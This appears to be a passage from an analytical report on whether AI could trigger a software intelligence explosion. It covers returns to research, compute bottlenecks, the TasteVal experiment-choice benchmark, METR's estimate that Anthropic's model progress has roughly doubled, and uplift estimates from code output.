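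Newer work uses data from language models. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated in 2025 that r was 1.89 for these models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision. Tadepalli, who collects these figures, gives a lower estimate of 1.07, based mainly on how much compute a model needs to run rather than to train. The compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of chips, so it is the better measure for this purpose.

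Tadepalli calculates r by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, by the logarithm of yearly growth in the staff of leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. The result is 1.07. The efficiency figure is the weaker of the two. The most direct evidence for it is the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this gives growth of 3.2-fold a year, but anything from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold fits the data. On its own, the 3.2-fold estimate would put r at about 1.4. Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training, which lower the combined estimate.

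The value of r also depends on how fast staff grew. It would be 1.4 if staff grew 1.9-fold a year and 0.8 if they grew 3.2-fold. The two growth rates also cover different periods, since most of the staffing data start in late 2022 and the running-cost data in April 2024. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. An AI company could probably supply much of this evidence from its own records.

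*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead expresses the threshold in terms of AI capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It calculates that each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. A rough calculation from the last two years suggests that the actual increase per point is smaller. This is consistent with an r above 1, because people still did much of the research in those years and better AI could raise only part of the total effort, whereas r describes what would happen if AI did all of it.

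### How much an error in r matters

The evidence cannot show whether r is above or below 1. For a while, this matters less than one might expect of a threshold. In Davidson and Houlden's model, under their central assumption about how much extra parallel labour helps, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula, assuming that the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant.

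| r | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.9 years | 2,600 years |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 1.6 years |
| 3.6 | 6 months | 7 months |

An r of 0.8 instead of 1.2 delays the thousandfold gain by about four months. A society that could not cope with that gain in nine months would probably not cope if it took thirteen. Values of r far from 1 make a much larger difference, and so does the amount by which software can still improve. For a billionfold gain, the same difference between 0.8 and 1.2 changes the wait by more than four years. But if software can only become a thousand times more efficient, the second column does not apply.

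### How much room is left

The research-growth equation has no ceiling, so when r is below 1, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Ord points out that the lack of a ceiling comes from the equation's simple form and lists several kinds of limit that could stop a real system.

The nearest limit to AI self-improvement may be flaws in the system that starts the process, which could stall it early. The next limits are those of training data, neural networks and silicon chips, any of which could stop progress well short of what physics allows. Even a perfect design would have limited energy and materials, since the solar system has only one star. Intelligence may also have limits. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, could still lose a game from a hopeless position, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

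Only some of these limits apply to software improving on fixed chips. Better chips and more energy would raise the others, but slowly. Ord adds that a system could stop improving before it came near any ideal, because it became too large and complex to manage.

Davidson and Houlden are almost alone in estimating how much more efficient software can become. They estimate that when AI first automates all AI research, software efficiency will still have room to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

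Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. If the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning take roughly 10^24 operations. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28, which would make people 10,000 times as efficient at learning as that AI. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allow for a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. Eth and Davidson put the largest training runs of early 2025 at close to 10^26 operations. If a run of that size were enough to train such a researcher, the gap would be only a hundredfold.

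Davidson and Houlden then ask how much better than a brain a learning system could be.

| Possible advantage over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
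| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better co-ordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The first row comes from the rule that a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of text for each of its adjustable numbers. A brain has around 10^14 connections but, at one observation a second, takes in only about 10^9 observations in thirty years. By that rule, it has far too little experience for its size. Davidson and Houlden admit that the rule may not hold for brains at all.

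Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10, because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up gives a total of 6 to 16.

Multiplying seven guesses produces a wide range even when each guess looks modest, and every row assumes that the advantage is real. If the rule about data does not apply to brains, the top of the range before Davidson and Houlden's correction falls from 14 to 9. Past experience gives little support for the higher figures. Davidson and Houlden report that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 once improved by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and that Epoch AI has no examples of a much larger gain over any period. This is weak evidence of a limit, since few people would spend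 years improving the training of an obsolete model, but most of the proposed range exceeds any gain researchers have observed.

More effective compute may also stop adding useful ability. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let present methods succeed in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers. The training signal would limit ability in those fields, so software could get much more efficient without getting much better at the work.

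In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limit, so the distance to that limit also affects how long progress keeps speeding up. With their central values, progress begins to slow once software is only about 70 times as efficient. If r started at 2.4, progress would keep speeding up until software was about 2.6 million times as efficient. They acknowledge that r might fall faster or more slowly than they assume. If it stayed near 1.2 until software was close to the limit, progress would speed up for most of the way.

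## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power

Even a high r might not keep software progress speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers can produce ideas quickly, but they have to test them by training or running models, and the chips can run only a limited number of tests, however many researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden's simulation and Cotra's estimate both use a formula in which enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Tadepalli's model of capability and efficiency leaves out experimental compute, so its results apply only if a shortage of experiments does not hold research back.

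### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and the company responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it cannot replace researchers with compute at all, the ratio stays the same and σ is 0.

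The constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

research output = (γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, each input is raised to the power −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 2. If σ is 1, output is 100^0.5, or 10. If σ is 2, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The table extends the example to other amounts of labour.

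| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

Output has a limit whenever σ is below 1, but the limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1. If σ were 0.5, compute would become a severe bottleneck almost at once, while at 0.9 a company would probably run into some other obstacle first.

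In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for a software intelligence explosion at different values of σ. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, which is the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it requires λ multiplied by labour's weight to exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot rise past its limit, so growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

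These conditions determine whether progress can keep accelerating, but a large one-off speed-up is possible even if they aren't met. With a σ of 0.8 and equal weights, automation could raise research output up to 16-fold. If λ is 0.6, software progress would then be about five times as fast, until new ideas became harder to find and progress began to slow.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, Whitfill and Wu calculated a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

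Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they based on its research compute divided by its training compute. They did this because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and those experiments take more compute as the models grow. The change gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

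A hypothetical example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2. Now suppose the largest models also take 100 times as much compute to train. The company can run only as many near-frontier experiments per researcher as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. Since the number per researcher hasn't changed despite the higher price, σ measured in these experiments is 0. The same purchases are therefore consistent with either value, depending on whether researchers need raw compute or near-frontier experiments.

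The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is better. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate depends only on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong".

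The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, yet it changed it completely.

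Progress during 2026 offers a rougher test. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that extra labour has made Anthropic about twice as fast without the company running short of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. With equal weights on labour and compute and a σ of 0.5, adding labour on fixed chips could bring research output close to double but never all the way. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

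But Anthropic's research compute probably grew during the acceleration. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone raises the pace by 37 per cent. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If so, the acceleration reflects labour and compute growing together and is only weak evidence of what labour could do alone.

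### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Researchers can find an improvement with little computing power if it works equally well in models of every size. Small experiments may miss an improvement that helps only in large models, and a company with a fixed stock of chips may never benefit from it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid individual improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction obtained by multiplying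 the separate gains.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. At a more demanding level of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and, for an early transformer, about 350 times at 2023 levels. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

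A company could therefore seem to make steady algorithmic progress without discovering anything new. If it had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only enlarged its training runs, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would have kept rising. That rise would stop if the company's supply of chips were fixed. However, the largest model in these experiments had only about 29 million adjustable numbers, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The reconstructed total of 3,360-fold is also well below 22,000.

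Better training data may account for some of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because the published estimates were too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public data with each year's public training methods, from 2019 to 2025, and compared the resulting models. For training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Runs of that size are tiny by current standards, so researchers can observe a good deal of progress without large experiments.

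In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. They combined many benchmarks into one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. Scale-dependent gains may explain part of the gap between 1.9 and 6. The narrower scope of Patel and Han's experiment may also contribute, because it covered only published methods and only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

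Evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress does not need ever-larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Eth and Davidson had estimated that the largest runs were already close to that size in early 2025, although Kaplan says that outside estimates for Anthropic's models have usually been too high.

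This counts against the idea that most new methods help only in much larger models. It is weaker evidence about experimental compute, because a company can keep its training runs the same size while running many more experiments. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that these gains make r look higher than it would be on fixed chips, but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent one, and training compute grows only a few-fold between the two.

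In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To simulate a fixed supply of chips, the company should instead use the new methods to train a model with 10^25 operations. Matching that model with the 2025 methods might take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a 2.5-fold gain.

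Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, this correction lowers it by about 24 per cent. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9, so even a "small" effect could matter this close to the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a larger cut, of 44 per cent, for much the same reason. Estimates without such an adjustment are probably too high. Companies could supply the missing figures by testing new methods at the previous year's scale.

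### Choosing experiments better

Extra thought can also get more out of each experiment. To measure this, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight research problems, in areas such as fine-tuning and selecting training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The results therefore depended mainly on judgement and little on programming skill. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

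Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard for comparison.

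Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this standard, equivalent to reaching the experts' final score in about 17 hours of chip time instead of 40. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between problems. Among the best models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

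The lead in final scores was much smaller. After 40 hours, Opus 5.5's improvement on a simple starting solution was only 14 per cent larger than the experts'. On this measure, the best models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. They now reach an expert's result much sooner, but improve on it only a little in the time that remains.

In the production function, choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding compute. With a σ of 0.5, 100 times the labour only doubled output. If each experiment were worth 2.3 ordinary ones, the same labour would raise output 4.5-fold, and the limit on output, however much labour was added, would rise from 2 to 4.6 times the original level. Better choices therefore raise this limit even when labour is a poor substitute for compute, but it keeps rising only while the choices keep improving.

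AI may also be able to skip some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030. Thinking more while experiments run may help too. A version of Opus 5.0 that was required to do this was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version and cost 53 per cent more, although the uncertainty interval for efficiency includes no improvement.

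There are also signs that the gains could run out. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted, and none contained a component new to the published literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The stronger systems mostly combined known methods, and the supply of useful combinations may be limited. But the human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new method.

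Clear feedback also helped the models. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and its accompanying data, and the efficiency of two earlier models fell by half or slightly more. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The experts had the scoring method, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against people who also lacked it.

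If the recent trend holds in real AI research, it could be enough to make the self-improvement loop sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 9 per cent, below the 15 per cent the loop needs. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better-chosen experiments and find that the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself in only part of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

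TasteVal cannot settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, because all its experiments were small. Choosing well among small experiments helps with large models only if the small results predict the large ones. If a company can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of full size, it can run 1,000 times as many with the same compute. That is a huge benefit, but it happens once, and further gains of this kind would require AI to learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments.

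### Measuring σ by experiment

Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ with randomised trials instead of inferring it from what companies buy. One design would give teams of AI agents the same problem and amount of labour but different amounts of compute. The teams should have far more labour than compute, as they would after automation. The table shows what a team with 100 units of labour would gain from ten times the compute, again with equal weights.

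| σ | Output with 1 unit of compute | Output with 10 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 9.2-fold |
| 1 | 10 | 31.6 | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 1.4-fold |

The gains differ enough that researchers could tell them apart even in a fairly noisy trial. But extra compute would also be valuable if its weight were higher than a half, so the researchers would also need to vary labour, perhaps with teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents at each level of compute. This would help them distinguish a shortage of chips from duplicated effort, the subject of Trammell's proposed test.

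Jaffe and Sherburn's data allow a crude comparison for researchers working alone. With every attempt cut off early, at points from 10 to 40 hours of chip time, Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. Better judgement was therefore worth about as much with 10 hours of compute as with 40. But a researcher who knew from the start that only 10 hours were available would have planned differently.

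The trial would also have to test whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. Once each team had chosen its best method, the organisers could use it to train models of several sizes, up to nearly the largest in use. If methods from teams with little compute kept their advantage in the large models, small experiments would be a good enough guide, and the more optimistic estimate of σ would be closer to the truth. If the advantage disappeared, extra labour would be of little use without large experiments.

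A trial lasting a few weeks would probably make compute look harder to replace than it is. Teams that suddenly have very few chips per researcher need time to learn which small experiments predict the results of large ones, and an AI company could spend months or years learning this.

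## How large the acceleration is today

The best measurement so far comes from Anthropic, where people still take part in the research. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program or a model can grade.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

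According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

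The most valuable data were scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and did not ask to try these models itself. METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it. Launch dates give a late and incomplete record of progress, because a company's researchers may work with a model for months before the public sees it, and some models are never released.

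METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

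Much of that range comes from one assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks. Suppose three successive models solve 60, 80 and 90 per cent of a set of tasks. If the last tasks are only a little harder than the rest, the third model is a smaller advance than the second. If they are far harder, it may be a larger advance, which would mean progress has sped up. The percentages alone can't settle which is true. This problem gets worse as models approach full marks, because few unsolved tasks are left to separate the best model from the second best. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point.

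A single large jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with the first Mythos model and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make this hard to maintain, because they continue along the steeper line. A jump combined with a lasting acceleration is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. If so, part of the 1.9 was a gain that Anthropic made once and may not repeat.

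The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores an unreliable measure of the true trend. Only the first explanation would lower the estimate for Anthropic, and the published data do not show which is right.

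METR's own judgement, that the figure is about 2, is less precise than any of these calculations. Its team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The judgement also draws on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative, including measures of progress taken during training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that a conclusion depended on hidden evidence, but not what the evidence was.

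Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers accelerate. That is a reasonable concern if the evidence is real, since a method that doubles one company's pace would be very useful to another. But the redactions leave outsiders with an index whose estimate could be as low as 1.1, plus the word of a team that has seen more of the evidence. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

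Despite these limits, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central result significant, and I. J. Good's argument is a reason to agree. Almost every plausible estimate of the acceleration factor is above 1, in a company where people still run the research.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

If the pace has doubled, the acceleration factor is 2 only if AI caused the whole increase. METR guessed that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

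Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

New training methods can also change the pace of progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. They arrived in the middle of METR's baseline period, so the old pace at Anthropic may average a slow stretch and a faster one. If so, comparing the past year with the faster stretch alone would give a smaller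 increase.

If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, and the acceleration factor is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The table shows the same calculation for METR's central figure and for the two values that would not have surprised METR.

| New pace ÷ old pace | AI caused half the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
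|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

The middle of this table gives the best single estimate of today's factor at Anthropic, but the evidence seems compatible with anything from 1.2 to about 2. The left-hand column deserves some weight because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share came from research compute, which Anthropic can increase while its training runs grow at the old rate.

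### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's statements moved towards the same figure during 2026. In April it described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's public statement in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. That statement came in a risk report covering February to July, which rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company held this view less confidently than before, because its best tests of research ability no longer distinguished between strong models.

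Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

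The two phrases describe almost the same pace, but they fall on different sides of the threshold of 2 in Anthropic's safety policy. A figure of 1.97 with an error of several tenths cannot show whether the company had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

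Estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 from the documentation for a Haiku model, before newer internal models raised the AECI figure to 1.9. Some forecasters who follow the subject closely had guessed too low. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

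In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

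The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects twofold progress, so the announcement is weaker evidence about today's factor than the headline suggests. It does show that the company's researchers, who can see everything METR had to leave out, expect the pace to reach that level.

Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line, but METR and the policy use different baselines. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average pace over 19 months and warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time. If the company's fastest earlier stretch was a quarter above the average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.6-fold increase by the policy's.

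### From overall progress to labour uplift

By Cotra's conversion, a doubling of overall progress means that algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. The low end follows from METR's guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase. If hardware and algorithms each supplied one unit of progress a year at the old pace, hardware still supplies one unit and algorithms now supply three. Without AI, the total would be 2.4 units, of which algorithms would supply 1.4. AI would then have made algorithmic progress 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of about 4.6. If AI caused the whole doubling, it would have made algorithmic progress 3 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of 9.

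Cotra's higher figure of about 10 allows for the easier ideas running out. To illustrate this effect with invented growth rates, suppose that Anthropic's staff and experimental compute both used to double every year, and that this was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. To sustain 2.5 times that rate, research input would have to double 2.5 times a year, which is about 5.7-fold annual growth.

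Compute still doubles, which contributes a factor of about 1.4 when raised to the power of one half. Labour must contribute the remaining factor of 4, which at the same power requires a 16-fold increase in labour. Hiring provides a doubling, so AI's uplift must grow eightfold in a year, or about 1.7-fold every three months. An uplift that starts at 6 would have to reach 10 after three months to keep the new pace.

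The same example shows how sensitive the figure is to the growth in staff and compute needed to offset ideas getting harder to find. If they had needed to grow by only 40 per cent a year, the uplift would have to rise about 2.7-fold in a year instead of eightfold, and would take about half a year to go from 6 to 10.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work, and the average in October was about 12 times. Under Cotra's formula, 12 times the labour makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast. If hardware and algorithms contributed equally at first, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

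Cotra finds this agreement surprisingly close, but a wrong poll result could easily have matched too, because the conversion depends heavily on its assumptions. Uplifts of 5 and 20 would each fit a pace of "about twice" under some reasonable set of assumptions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Estimating uplift from code output

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In METR's note on researcher uplift, Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

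Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. If both kinds of work matter equally, research output is

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and no change in the other work, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

When researchers produce eight times as much code, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would write little more of it than they needed and spend the time they saved on other things. To produce eight times as much code anyway, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast, in about 17 per cent of their time. The freed time would make them 2.7 times as productive.

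Suppose instead that coding can easily replace other research work, with an elasticity of substitution of 2. Researchers would then spend about 83 per cent of their day on code and would need to write it only 4.8 times as fast. They would be 2.9 times as productive, which is nearly the same uplift as in the other case, although the two laboratories would work very differently.

The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be, because AI often writes more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of 2.1.

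Researchers also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code is worth very little, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, which implies an uplift of about 1.6. AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most. After such corrections, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. If research speed scales with labour to the power of 0.55, a figure Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, this uplift would make research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast.

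Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring is far below Cotra's 10 for October, partly because Kwa leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. Anthropic's models also improved in between. In an October securities filing, the company reported that code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The square root of 45 is 6.7, which would nearly close the gap.

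That calculation is much less reliable than the one for spring, when the answer barely depended on how well code replaces other work, but only because the increase was close to eightfold. At 45 times the code, the same model gives an uplift of 3.7 if code is a poor replacement for other work and about 12 if it is a good one. The two company figures also use different baselines. The measure rose more than fivefold in one quarter with no comparable jump in the capability index, so it probably includes a lot of code that contributes little to research. Lines of code were a useful guide when AI wrote a few times as many as people had, but they are becoming a poor one.

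### Why self-reports mislead

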